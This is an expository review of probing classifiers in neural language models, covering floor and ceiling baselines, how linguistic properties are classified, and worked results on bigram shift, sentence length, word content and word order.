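# Linguistic Properties Probed in Neural Language Models: From Sentence Length to Meaning and Speaker Traits

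## How a probe tests for a linguistic property

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property of a piece of language from the internal numbers of a neural network. The network is most often a language model, which assigns probabilities to the next word or word fragment of a text. A language model has millions or billions of numerical weights, and a linguist can learn almost nothing by inspecting them one by one, so researchers use probes instead. If a simple classifier can predict from the model's internal state whether the subject of a sentence is plural, that state must contain something that correlates with grammatical number.

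*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) critically reviews the method, which had by then been applied to a wide variety of models and properties. Belinkov dates the earliest studies to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word vectors to predict morphological, syntactic and semantic properties. Within three years, other groups had applied the method to machine translation systems and sentence vectors, and Alain and Bengio had proposed it for computer vision.

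In this literature, a property is a rule that gives each unit of language (a word, a pair of words, a sentence, a recording, an author) a label or a number. The same probe accuracy can support different conclusions depending on the property. A classifier can guess some labels from the words alone, without using the model. Other labels make sense only within a particular theory of grammar. For a few, there is evidence that the model relies on them when it produces its output.

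### From text to vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) briefly explains how they work. The model takes a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a large table with one row of numbers for every item in the vocabulary. That row is the token's starting vector. It is the same wherever the token occurs, so "bank" starts with the same numbers whether it means the side of a river or a place that holds money.

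The layers then change it. Each layer adds two things to the vector of each token: the output of an attention step, which brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and the output of a feed-forward step, which works on one token's vector at a time. In short,

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output.

The model computes one vector per token at each layer, and after the last layer it converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. A ten-token sentence in a model with 32 layers yields 330 vectors, counting each token's starting vector. These vectors are the model's representations, and a probe takes one of them, or a combination, as its input.

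A probe's score depends on which layer its vectors come from, and from which point inside that layer. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compared these choices in Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 models. Choosing the best layer and point raised scores by up to 4 percentage points, and intermediate layers did better than the final one. Always taking the vectors about 60% of the way up the model, after the layer's second normalisation step, beat the study's baseline in 21 of 24 tasks. A poor score at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the whole model lacks a property.

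Many properties belong to a whole sentence rather than to a single token. Sentences vary in length, but a classifier needs an input of fixed size, so researchers pool the token vectors into one. If a three-token sentence has the vectors (1, 4), (3, 0) and (2, 5), mean pooling averages each position and gives (2, 3). Max pooling takes the largest value in each position and gives (3, 5). Last-token pooling keeps only the final vector, (2, 5). All three methods discard information, and this loss can determine the probe's result. For example, if each word has one fixed vector regardless of context, the mean is the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

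### The steps of an experiment

The researcher first freezes the model so that its weights do not change during the experiment. Otherwise, training would teach the model the property, and a good score would show only that the model can learn it. The researcher then runs a set of sentences through the frozen model and stores the representations it produces.

Each sentence also needs a label, which can come from human annotators, an automatic parser, or the way the researcher built the data. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) translated English probing data into French and Chinese and recomputed the labels, because a sentence that is short in one language may be longer in another. Parser labels also contain mistakes. In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018),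 a team member checked 200 sentences for each task that used parser labels and found that between 84% and 88% of the labels were correct.

Researchers then split the labelled representations into a training set, a validation set for choosing the probe's settings, and a test set for scoring it on examples not used in training. Conneau and colleagues used 100,000, 10,000 and 10,000 sentences respectively. The probe is usually either linear, in which case it multiplies every number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results, or a small neural network with one hidden layer. Some studies, such as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), also train a second probe on arbitrary labels that it could only memorise, and subtract its score from that of the first. The difference is called selectivity.

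Belinkov gives these components a notation that makes their number plain. The original model is a function f that maps an input x to an output ŷ, and D_O is the dataset on which its developers trained it. The representation of x at layer l is f_l(x). The probe g maps f_l(x) to a predicted property ẑ, and D_P is the probing dataset, made up of inputs with their true labels z. In Belinkov's own illustration, f sorts texts by sentiment while g predicts parts of speech from its intermediate layers. The result of the experiment is

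PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P),

where PERF is accuracy or some other measure. People tend to quote the result as a fact about f. It depends on all four arguments, and a different probe or a different set of test sentences can change it with the model untouched.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

We cannot judge whether a probe's score is high or low from the number alone. Belinkov raises this problem with a hypothetical score of 87.8. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points.

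Let T be the property, I the full input that the model received, and O some restricted description of that input, such as its word counts. For numerical properties the usual score is R², the share of the variance in T that a prediction accounts for. It is 0 for someone who always guesses the mean and 1 for perfect prediction. Garg defines

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

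The term E[Var(T | O)] is the uncertainty about T that remains, on average, once one knows O. The floor is therefore the best R² that anyone could reach from the simple cues in O, and the ceiling is the best that anyone could reach from the whole input. Their difference is the headroom, the range in which a probe can show more than the simple cues give. The normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

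U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For properties that are categories, accuracy replaces R². A U of 0 means that the probe does no better than the cues, and a U of 1 means that it does as well as the input allows. U can also be negative, because a probe can score below the floor set by the cues.

One of Garg's reanalyses shows why the correction matters. Gurnee and Tegmark had trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B to predict dates from names, and the probe reached an R² of 0.79 for both historical figures and works of entertainment. Garg then trained ordinary classifiers on the spelling of the names, without any language model. These classifiers reached 0.60 for the historical figures but only 0.16 for the entertainment titles. With the ceiling at 1, U is therefore 0.46 for the historical figures and 0.75 for the entertainment titles, even though the probe scored the same on both.

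Headroom can disappear because the floor is high or because the ceiling is low. The floor was high for statements that one number is larger than another. Garg's wording-only classifier told true from false with an accuracy of 0.99, so a probe could barely improve on it. The same happens in Garg's reanalysis of probes for the age and gender of a chatbot's user. The ceiling is low when the input barely reveals the property, as when a three-word message gives little evidence of its writer's age. Garg proves that no probe on a representation can beat the ceiling, whether the network is trained or untrained, because a representation is a function of the input.

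In practice, both the floor and the ceiling are estimates. The floor depends on what the chosen classifiers learn from the chosen cues, so a stronger classifier could raise it and lower U. For most language data, nobody can compute the ceiling, so Garg sets it to 1, which can only lower a positive U. The two errors affect U in opposite directions, so Garg treats its values as approximate when the ceiling is set this way.

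Some baselines do not fit the definition neatly. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probed a small model for categories from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and compared the result with that of a probe that used only features such as a token's frequency, its length in characters, whether it starts with a space, and the norm (geometric length) of its vector. This baseline is close to a floor, but the norm comes from the model, so the baseline is not fully independent of what it is meant to check.

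### A worked example: has someone swapped two words?

One example is bigram shift, one of ten probing tasks that Conneau and colleagues published in 2018. A bigram is a pair of adjacent words. Half of the task's sentences came unchanged from a corpus of books. In the other half, the team swapped the words in one random bigram, as in "What you are doing out there?" The probe must classify each sentence as intact or altered.

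BiLSTM-max, one of the older models, is a recurrent network that processes the sentence once from left to right and once from right to left, joins the two resulting vectors for each word, and then applies max pooling to produce one vector for the sentence. Its input consisted of pretrained fastText word vectors. The team trained it on several tasks, including English-to-French translation, froze it, and trained a probe with one hidden layer on its sentence vectors.

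The classes are balanced, so guessing gives 50.0% accuracy. A classifier on word frequencies scored 49.5%, because swapping words does not change their counts. The mean of the fastText vectors scored 50.8%. Word bigrams help because a swap can create an odd sequence, such as "what you are" in a question, and a simple classifier on bigram statistics reached 63.8%. The translation encoder reached 73.7%.

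The human score of 98.0 serves as a ceiling. The team asked crowdworkers to judge 1,000 of the test sentences, discarded the answers of people who did badly on control items, and took the majority vote over about twelve judgements per sentence. The score is below 100 partly because a random swap sometimes produces an acceptable sentence.

With bigram statistics as the floor, U = (73.7 − 63.8) / (98.0 − 63.8) = 9.9 / 34.2 = 0.29. Other reference points give other values:

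| Reference point | Its accuracy | U of the translation encoder (73.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 0.49 |
| Word-bigram statistics | 63.8 | 0.29 |
| The same encoder, untrained | 70.6 | 0.11 |

The result can correctly be given as half of the available distance, somewhat less than a third, or about a tenth, depending on the question.

The last row is surprising because the probe reaches an accuracy of 70.6 on an encoder with random weights, which has not been trained on any sentences. This baseline differs from a floor, which restricts the information available. The bigram classifier, for example, has access only to pairs of words, whereas the untrained network receives the whole sentence. Conneau and colleagues point out that multiplying the word vectors by a random recurrent matrix crudely encodes position, and the probe can learn to use that code from 100,000 labelled examples. The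 fastText word vectors are also already trained. The 70.6 therefore reflects the combined effect of good word vectors, the architecture and the probe, and learning to translate added the remaining 3.1 points.

A trained encoder can beat either kind of baseline and still fall short of the other. Conneau and colleagues also tested BiLSTM-last, which keeps only the last vector instead of max pooling. It scored 49.8, which is chance, when untrained and 62.3 after training on translation. That gain of 12.5 points is four times the gain with max pooling, but the result is below the bigram classifier's 63.8. A BiLSTM-max encoder trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored 65.1 on bigram shift, which is better than the bigram classifier but worse than the same encoder with random weights.

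The choice of probe also affects the result. With logistic regression, a linear method, the untrained and translation-trained BiLSTM-max encoders scored 70.3 and 71.2. The gain from training shrinks to less than a point, and U, measured against the untrained network, falls to 0.03. Most of what this encoder learned about word order from translation was not in a form that a linear probe could extract.

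A human score only approximates the ceiling. On tasks with parser labels, an encoder that had learned to reproduce the same parser's output beat the human score (95.1 against 88.0 for subject number) because it had also learned the parser's mistakes. Bigram shift does not have this problem because its labels come from the swap itself. Raising its ceiling from 98.0 to 100 lowers U above the bigram floor only from 0.29 to 0.27.

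*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) still uses this task, along with others of the ten, to probe large language models layer by layer. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested the wider question of whether a sentence is grammatical, probing 25 models on 67 datasets of minimal pairs (two sentences that differ in one respect, one acceptable and the other not). The share of datasets on which the probe succeeded ranged from 13.4% for the tiny Pythia-14m to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. These figures count datasets, so they aren't comparable to the 73.7, but they suggest that the encoders of 2018 are a poor guide to what current models represent.

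### Decodable, decodable beyond simple cues, used

Reports of probing experiments often slide between three claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that a property is *decodable*, meaning that a probe predicts it from the representations of new examples better than chance. The evidence is a held-out score compared with the chance level. Bigram shift passes easily, since the translation encoder scores almost 24 points above chance and the sampling error with 10,000 test sentences is about half a percentage point. But for many properties the claim is nearly uninformative, because any information about the input text in the model's vectors is also in the text itself, and an untrained network may pass the same test.

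A stronger claim is that the property is *decodable beyond simple cues*. This claim requires a floor based on simple cues, which the researcher must specify in advance. The translation encoder scores 73.7, above the bigram floor, but the bigram classifier learned only from the task's training sentences, and counts from a much larger corpus would probably do better. The further claim that the model *learned* the property in training also requires the untrained baseline. A score at or below the floor does not prove that the representation adds nothing to the cues. The BiLSTM-last encoder, at 62.3, may have lost some bigram information and gained other information that bigrams lack. Conditional probing tests for this by giving one probe both the cues and the representation and checking whether it outperforms a probe given the cues alone. Garg shows that, with ideal predictors, U can understate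 what a representation adds to the cues but cannot overstate it.

No probe score, however far above the floor, can establish the strongest claim, that the model *uses* the property. As Belinkov stresses, the researcher trains the probe g after the model f has produced its representations, and nothing in the procedure connects what g finds with what f outputs. Representations can even contain information that doesn't help the model with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which every example had the same value of a property, so that the property could not help, and probes could still predict it from the representations.

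To show that a model uses a property, a researcher must change how the property is encoded inside the model and check whether the output changes as expected. Conneau and colleagues did not attempt this, so it is unknown whether their translation encoder relied on its sensitivity to swapped words when it translated. Other studies have intervened, with mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust a language model's representations, and the model got better at agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from the representations and found that removing a property with a high probing score did not always make the model much worse at predicting words. Linguistic properties also tend to occur together, so removing one may damage others. Feder and colleagues therefore trained one classifier adversarially to remove the target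 property and a second alongside it to protect the properties that should stay.

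## How researchers sort linguistic properties

Researchers have probed language models for several hundred properties, including bigram shift. Most reviews sort these properties by the levels of traditional linguistics, which are the structure of words (morphology), the structure of sentences (syntax), meaning (semantics) and the organisation of longer texts (discourse). The levels make convenient headings but are a poor guide to interpreting a probe's score, because researchers often assign the same property to different levels, and the floor for scores can differ greatly between two properties at the same level.

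### The published classifications

In *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, Belinkov and Glass (2018) listed the properties that earlier studies had examined. These ranged from basic ones, such as sentence length, word position, word presence and simple word order, to morphological, syntactic and semantic information. For speech models, they added phonetic information, speaker, style and accent. They gave no rule for placing a new property, since property was only one of three dimensions on which they sorted studies, along with the method and the part of the network examined.

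Conneau and colleagues sorted their ten tasks by what solving them requires. Two are surface tasks, which require only looking at the words: predicting the sentence's length and telling which of 1,000 words it contains. Three are syntactic: bigram shift, the depth of the sentence's parse tree, and the sequence of phrases at the top of that tree. The remaining five also depend on sentence structure, but the team called them semantic because they require some understanding of what the sentence denotes. They are the tense of the main verb, the number (singular or plural) of the subject, the number of the object, whether a word has been replaced with an odd one, and whether the order of two clauses has been reversed.

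*Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 208 English probing datasets, sorted by the aspect of language they test. Morphology (19 datasets) covers the structure of words, syntax (75) covers the structure of sentences, and semantics (67) covers the meaning of words. Reasoning (19) covers logical deduction and related matters such as negation and speculation. Discourse (28) covers context, such as the rhetorical relation between two passages. Waldis and colleagues call morphology and syntax formal because both concern grammatical rules and statistical patterns. They call the other three types functional, meaning that they relate to practical abilities such as interpreting the sentiment of a text.

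Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, worked from the bottom up. They collected 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models, started from the terms that the articles themselves used, and merged these into 11 categories:

- dependency parsing and constituency, meaning the relations between words and the grouping of words into phrases
- hierarchical structure, such as tree depth and recursion
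- word order
- agreement and feature-checking
- part of speech and other lexical properties
- negation and negative polarity items, which are words such as "any" and "ever" that need a negative or similar context
- binding and coreference, or which noun a pronoun refers to
- ellipsis and filler–gap dependencies, where a word is missing or stands far from its usual place
- argument structure and constructions
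- typology, or differences between languages
- benchmarks, a category for test suites that mix several of the others

Five test cases show how far these classifications diverge.

| Property | Conneau and colleagues | Waldis and colleagues | Graichen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main clause | Semantic | Semantics | Agreement and feature-checking |
| Number of the subject | Semantic | Syntax | Agreement and feature-checking |
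| Subject-verb agreement | No task | Morphology | Agreement and feature-checking |
| Negation | No task | Reasoning | Negation and negative polarity items |
| Words such as "any" | No task | Semantics | Negation and negative polarity items |

Every entry in the last column is syntactic because the review was about syntax. The survey *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* (López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues, 2025) sorts 160 works by linguistic discipline. It covers number and tense under morphology, subject-verb agreement mainly under syntax, and negation under semantics. Within three years, researchers have variously placed negation under reasoning, syntax or semantics.

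Conneau and colleagues call the boundary between their syntactic and semantic tasks "somewhat arbitrary". They class tense and number as semantic because a model that takes each word as a single unit has no access to endings such as the "-ed" in "walked" or the "-s" in "dogs". It must have learned in some other way that "walked" describes a past event, and the team counts this as knowledge of what the sentence denotes. The argument is weaker for models whose tokens are pieces of words, since a separate "-ed" token would mark the past tense directly. Many current models use byte-pair encoding, which, as López-Otal and colleagues point out, divides text by a compression procedure that ignores morphemes. The ending may therefore be a separate token in some verbs but not in others, and by this criterion tense could count as semantic for some verbs and not for others within a single model.

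How a property is classified can also depend on the task. Waldis and colleagues put tense under semantics because the probe has to name the tense of a sentence, but say it could count as syntax if the probe had to detect a wrongly formed tense instead. They put subject number under syntax, although Conneau and colleagues had grouped it with tense because the probe has to name it too. They list "any" under syntax in a written list in their appendix, but under semantics in their tables and in their total of 67 semantic datasets.

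These disagreements would persist under a better scheme, because most of the properties involve several levels at once. Labeling the number of a subject, for example, requires finding the subject (syntax) and reading its ending (morphology). If the subject is "sheep", it may also require working out how many animals the sentence is about. The choice of level affects the reported results because researchers average scores within levels. In *Holmes*, 20 of the 67 semantic datasets concern semantic proto-roles (for instance, whether the thing a verb describes exists physically), so this one phenomenon strongly affects the average for semantics.

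### Distinctions that cut across the levels

A probe's score is easier to interpret if we know what unit is labeled, where the label comes from, how much the word type alone determines the label, and how far away in the text the evidence for the label lies. A word type is a word as a dictionary item, as opposed to one occurrence of it.

The unit determines which vectors the probe receives. Waldis and colleagues use four kinds of input: a text, a pair of texts, a span of words within a text, and a pair of spans. They average the vectors within each text or span and, for a pair, join the two averages. Their negation datasets cover all four kinds. In one, the probe predicts whether a text contains a negation. In another, it predicts whether a span is the negating word or the words it negates, and in a third, whether the negating word in one span applies to the words in a second. A probe can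 often detect a negated text from the word "not", so a high score on the first task is weak evidence that the model represents what "not" applies to, even though a review would list both tasks under negation.

When a label describes a person, as age does, a thousand messages from ten people provide only ten independent examples. Researchers must also keep all of a person's messages together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the probe can predict age correctly by identifying the writer.

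Labels come from several kinds of sources, each with its own kind of error. Some labels are counts, such as sentence length, for which Conneau and colleagues set the accuracy ceiling at 100%. Waldis and colleagues label readability with the Flesch score, which uses only average sentence length and syllables per word, so a probe trained on these labels largely tests for the length of sentences and words.

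Other labels record whether the researcher altered the sentence, as in bigram shift. Some altered sentences read as well as the originals. In one example from Conneau and colleagues' odd-word task, someone pulls a large round onion out of a vessel, where the original sentence had a cork. People scored only 81.2% on this task and 85.0% on the one with reversed clauses, well below their score on bigram shift.

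Labels for phrase structure and many other grammatical properties are defined only within a theory of grammar, so they carry that theory's assumptions as well as any mistakes by the annotators or the parser. This makes a failed probe hard to interpret, because the model may have organised the sentence in a way the theory does not describe. Belinkov and Glass mention two studies in which networks built their own trees while learning to judge whether one sentence follows from another. These networks did better than networks trained with linguists' trees, and their trees did not resemble those of any known linguistic theory.

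For properties such as sentiment or the difficulty of a word, the label is a human judgement, so the highest achievable score depends on how well people agree. To choose control items for crowdworkers, two members of Conneau and colleagues' team independently judged 200 sentences from each altered-sentence task and kept only those on which they agreed.

Finally, some labels are facts about a person. In *Automatic detection of speaker attributes based on utterance text*, Wang, Kathol and Bratt (2011) predicted a speaker's age, gender, region and native-speaker status from words alone, years before probing became common. The speakers had reported their own region. Readers can't check such a label against the text the way they can check a part of speech.

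Parts of speech show the role of the word type most clearly. "Cucumber" is a noun wherever it occurs, while "hit" may be a noun or a verb. For words like "cucumber", a probe can succeed by memorising a list of words and their parts of speech, and the model's starting vectors already contain all the information it needs. The design of the data can reduce this advantage. In their tense task, Conneau and colleagues ensured that no verb form was a target in both the training and test sets, so the probe could not memorise the answer for each verb. Minimal pairs can reduce it further. In *Holmes*, a probe has to accept "A sketch of lights does not appear" and reject the same sentence with "do". Both "does" and "do" are correct in some sentences and wrong in others, so a list of single words is not enough to solve the task.

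The same pair shows how properties differ in the distance between the words they depend on. The verb has to agree with "sketch", even though the plural noun "lights" is closer. The word just before "cucumber" is often enough to mark it as a noun, while a discourse relation may depend on two passages some way apart. Waldis and colleagues assume that this difference in distance explains why models represent formal properties better than functional ones, but their experiments do not separate distance from the other differences between the two groups. A probe may also be able to use closer evidence than a property's definition implies. The verbs of a sentence tend to share a tense, so a probe can often predict the tense of the main verb from another verb without finding the main clause.

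Probe results also depend on whether the evidence for a property comes before or after the probed word. An encoder model computes each token's vector from the words on both sides, while a decoder, the usual type in chatbots, uses only the token itself and those before it. In "The sheep were asleep", the word "were" shows that "sheep" is plural, but it comes after the noun. A decoder's vector for "sheep" cannot contain that evidence at any layer, so a low score for the number of such nouns may be due to where the probe was applied rather than what the model failed to learn.

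The next table applies these distinctions to the main kinds of property. Each entry describes the usual form of the task, which can vary with the dataset's design.

| Property | Unit | Source of the label | How far the word type fixes it | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Sentence | Count | Barely | Whole sentence |
| Word content | Sentence | Count | Completely | One word |
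| Word order | Sentence | Alteration by the researcher | Not at all | Often adjacent words |
| Number, gender, case, tense | Word, or one word in a sentence | Grammatical annotation | Largely, where the form shows it | The word and those near it |
| Part of speech | Word | Grammatical annotation | Largely | The word and its neighbours |
| Phrase and dependency structure | Span, pair of words or sentence | Annotation under a theory of syntax | Partly | From adjacent words to the whole sentence |
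| Subject-verb agreement | Sentence or pair of words | Grammatical rule, often with minimal pairs | Not at all in balanced pairs | Subject and verb, at any distance |
| Word meaning | Word, alone or in context | Dictionary or human judgement | Largely, except for ambiguous words | The word, its neighbours and the topic |
| Sentence meaning | Sentence or pair of sentences | Human judgement or alteration | Partly, through telling words | Whole sentence or beyond |
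| Speech sounds | Short stretch of audio | Phonetic transcription | Partly, since a word has a usual pronunciation | The sound and its neighbours |
| Speaker identity, sex and accent | Recording | Facts about a person | Barely | Spread over the recording |
| Age, gender and other author traits | Text or author | Facts about a person, often self-reported | Partly, through choice of words | Spread over the text |

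Tense and part of speech are almost alike in the table, although Waldis and colleagues class tense as functional and part of speech as formal. For both, the first step is to check how well a list of words alone would predict the property. Subject number and subject-verb agreement share a category in Graichen and colleagues' review but differ in the table. A noun's ending usually shows its number, whereas agreement is a relation between two words, so a good score on agreement is harder to explain by memorised words. Speaker identity doesn't fit any of the five types in *Holmes*, but it raises much the same labelling and sampling problems as an author's age.

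### What researchers have studied

Research has covered these properties unevenly. Waldis and colleagues screened about 28,000 papers published between 2015 and August 2023 and found 274 that probed language models for linguistic phenomena. These studies used 289 tasks and 161 models, but most combinations of task and model remain untested. Researchers had tried even the most probed task, part of speech, on only 23% of the models, and only three models had been tested on more than 20% of the tasks. Papers that propose or criticise probing methods used only 36 tasks and 24 models. As a result, much of the advice on how to probe rests on few properties.

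Reviews that count papers by linguistic level find the same imbalance. Of the 160 works López-Otal and colleagues reviewed, 113 deal with syntax, 82 with semantics and 38 with morphology (many deal with more than one), but only six deal with discourse and one with pragmatics, the study of meaning in use. They found none on phonology, but they had excluded models that process sound. These counts depend on which papers reviewers decide to include. When pairs of annotators judged whether a paper concerned linguistic knowledge inside a model, they agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

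Most of this research tests English. Graichen and colleagues found that 69% of the articles they reviewed tested only English and 91% included it. In López-Otal and colleagues' survey, 145 of the 160 works (also 91%) include English, and German is next with 21. This focus on English especially limits conclusions about inflection, because English nouns have no grammatical gender and so little case marking that there are few forms for probing case.

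The choice of models is just as narrow. BERT, an encoder that Google released in 2018, accounts for 30% of the results in Graichen and colleagues' database, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. Its base version has 110 million parameters, far fewer than current chatbots. Because BERT uses the words on both sides of each token, its scores on properties such as whether "sheep" is singular or plural do not carry over to decoders, which use only the preceding words. Researchers have since turned to decoders, but also away from probing. The number of probing studies on bidirectional models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. Graichen and colleagues connect this drop with Belinkov's critique.

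Researchers also tend to use different methods for different properties. Probing is the most common method for phrase structure and part of speech, where annotated text is plentiful and the task is easy to frame as classification. For negation and binding, researchers have mostly looked at a model's output, for example by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences of a minimal pair. Because 62% of the articles study a single syntactic category, comparing two properties usually means comparing studies that used different models, data and probes.

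## Sentence length, word content and word order

A reader can identify a sentence's length, its words and their order without knowing any grammar, so the labels contain almost no mistakes and the highest possible accuracy is 100%. A probe for one of these properties tests how much information about the text remains usable after a network has turned it into vectors.

In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) used 200,000 Wikipedia sentences to build separate prediction tasks for sentence length, word content and word order.

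- Length: the probe receives the sentence vector and picks one of eight ranges of word counts (5–8, 9–12, 13–16, 17–20, 21–25, 26–29, 30–33 and 34–70). Always picking the commonest range gives 20.1%.
- Word content: the probe receives the sentence vector and the vector of one word, and decides whether that word is in the sentence. Chance is 50%.
- Word order: the probe receives the sentence vector and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and decides which came first. Chance is again 50%.

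In the content task, a probe could do well by memorising which words tend to be right answers. To prevent this, the team used only absent words that were the right answer for some other sentence.

They compared two encoders. One averages the word2vec vectors of the words in the sentence (word2vec gives each word a fixed vector, learned from the words that occur near it). The other is an LSTM autoencoder, in which a recurrent network compresses the sentence into one vector and a second network is trained to reproduce the sentence from it.

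With enough dimensions, the LSTM vectors gave 82% to 87% accuracy on sentence length and up to 91% on word order. Averaged word vectors reached 45% to 65% on length and 70% on order. Averaged vectors with 100 or 300 dimensions beat the LSTM by a wide margin on word content. The LSTM's content score peaked at 750 dimensions and fell at 1,000, even though the autoencoder kept getting better at reproducing sentences.

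A probe on averaged word vectors beat chance by at least 20 points on both sentence length and word order. This is surprising because averaging divides out the number of words and ignores their order.

### Why an average reveals length

Adi and colleagues tested whether sentence length was being predicted from words typical of long sentences. They replaced every word with a random one from the dictionary and repeated the length test. Accuracy dropped only slightly, so word identity was not the main cue. The norm (geometric length) of the average word vector was a better candidate, because it shrank as sentences grew longer.

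Simple statistics predict this. Treat the n word vectors v₁, …, vₙ as independent random vectors with mean zero, and let s² be the expected squared norm of one of them. Their average is m = (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n, and

E‖m‖² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ E[vᵢ · vⱼ] = (1/n²) × n × s² = s²/n.

The double sum has n² terms, but two different independent vectors with mean zero have an expected dot product of zero. Only the n terms that pair a vector with itself remain. The typical norm of the average is therefore s/√n. If single words have a typical norm of 1, we get:

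| Words in the sentence | Typical norm of the average |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1/√4 = 0.50 |
| 16 | 1/√16 = 0.25 |
| 25 | 1/√25 = 0.20 |

As the number of words grows, the norm of their average falls quickly at first and then flattens out. The norm differs by about 0.09 between averages of 5 and 8 words, but by less than 0.01 between averages of 30 and 33. Adi and colleagues saw the same flattening in their data.

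Real word vectors fit these assumptions only roughly. If their mean is a nonzero vector μ, and s² measures the spread around it, the expected squared norm is ‖μ‖² + s²/n, which approaches ‖μ‖² as the sentence gets longer. Words in one sentence also share a topic, so their vectors tend to point in similar directions, which slows the decline.

Other ways of pooling word vectors also preserve information about sentence length. The norm of a sum grows as √n, where n is the number of words, and Conneau and colleagues got similar probing results whether they summed word vectors or averaged them. With max pooling, the largest of n numbers tends to grow with n. These effects occur without any training on length, so a length score from pooled vectors means little unless we compare it with the score of plain averaged word vectors. In Conneau and colleagues' version of the task, which sorts sentences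 into six length ranges, those averages scored 66.6%, while a classifier using word frequencies scored 22.7%.

### Why an average seems to reveal order

Averaging word vectors gives the same result for every word order, so the probe must use other information to reach 70% accuracy on word order. When Adi and colleagues removed the sentence vector and gave the probe only the two word vectors, its accuracy fell by only about 3 points. English words tend to appear in certain positions, so a probe given "the" and "ended" can guess that "the" came first without any information about the sentence. The remaining 3 points may come from the other words in the sentence, which can make one order of the pair more likely.

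In a second control, the team shuffled the words of every sentence, encoded the shuffled sentences, and tested whether the shuffled order could be recovered from the encodings. Accuracy dropped to chance for the averaged word vectors, because averaging discards word order. It barely changed for the LSTM, although the LSTM had been trained only on normal text.

The right baseline for this task is therefore about 67%, the score from word pairs alone, rather than 50%. The averages close about a tenth of the gap between that baseline and 100%, and the best LSTM closes almost three quarters of it.

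Adi and colleagues also tested skip-thought, an encoder trained to predict the sentences before and after the one it encodes. It handled shuffled text less well than the LSTM. Shuffling lowered its accuracy from 82.1% to 68.2% on sentence length and from 81.1% to 76.5% on word order, so its encoding depends partly on normal English word order.

Whole sentences show the same redundancy as word pairs. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) took the words of a sentence without their order and searched for the order to which a language model assigned the highest probability. Models performed worse on nearly all of a standard set of language-understanding tasks when the input was shuffled, but they recovered most or all of the loss when given the reconstructed order.

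### Word content has almost no headroom

Conneau and colleagues changed the content task so that the probe needs only the sentence vector. They chose 1,000 mid-frequency words and collected sentences that contain exactly one of them. The probe has to identify which word each sentence contains. A classifier on word frequencies scored 97.8%, since the answer is one of the words it counts. That leaves 2.2 points for an encoder to improve on this baseline, and every encoder they tested scored below it. The task shows how easily a probe can recover words from the sentence vector, but it can't show that an encoder has learned something beyond simple cues.

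A sentence vector may contain words that a probe fails to detect. Conneau and colleagues' autoencoders scored only 16.8% to 23.3% on word content, although they were trained to reproduce every word of the sentence. The researchers suggest that these vectors store the words in a form too complex for the probe to decode easily.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that transformers map different input texts to different internal representations, both at random initialisation and after training. They found no two texts with the same representation in billions of comparisons on six language models, and they wrote an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input from the hidden vectors. Sentence length, words and word order are therefore recoverable in principle, even from an untrained transformer. If a probe scores poorly on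 a transformer's full set of vectors, it has failed to extract information that is present, though pooling those vectors can destroy that information.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in current models, a linear probe identifies the input token most accurately in the earliest layers and least accurately around the middle of the network. Accuracy then partly recovers before dropping again near the end.

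A model's architecture also affects what probes can recover. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examined a model with multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by storing a compressed vector for each token. At layer 12, a probe identified the token with 73% accuracy from the compressed vector and 97% from the full vector. Accuracy for the token's position, divided into 16 ranges, was 22% and 37%, respectively. Guessing among 16 equal ranges would give about 6%, so the compressed vector retains some positional information, although the paper describes position scores of 13% to 22% as near chance.

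### Do better models discard length?

Conneau and colleagues probed their encoders after each round of training on translation and found that the length score fell as the translations improved. They also compared more than 40 sentence encoders on practical tasks such as sentiment classification and judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. Encoders with high word-content scores did better on all of these tasks, while those with high length scores did worse on most of them. The team concluded that models tend to lose information about length as they capture deeper linguistic properties.

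Their own scores can be used to test this reading. Each cell below gives accuracy on sentence length, then on word content. The gated ConvNet, a convolutional network, combines the vectors of neighbouring words and adds a code for each word's position.

| What the encoder trained on | BiLSTM-last | BiLSTM-max | Gated ConvNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | 36.7 / 43.8 | 73.3 / 88.8 | 90.3 / 17.1 |
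| Translation into French | 83.5 / 55.6 | 80.1 / 58.3 | 84.8 / 41.3 |
| Reproducing the sentence | 99.3 / 23.3 | 99.1 / 17.5 | 99.4 / 16.8 |
| Writing out its parse tree | 94.0 / 14.0 | 93.3 / 10.3 | 96.5 / 8.7 |
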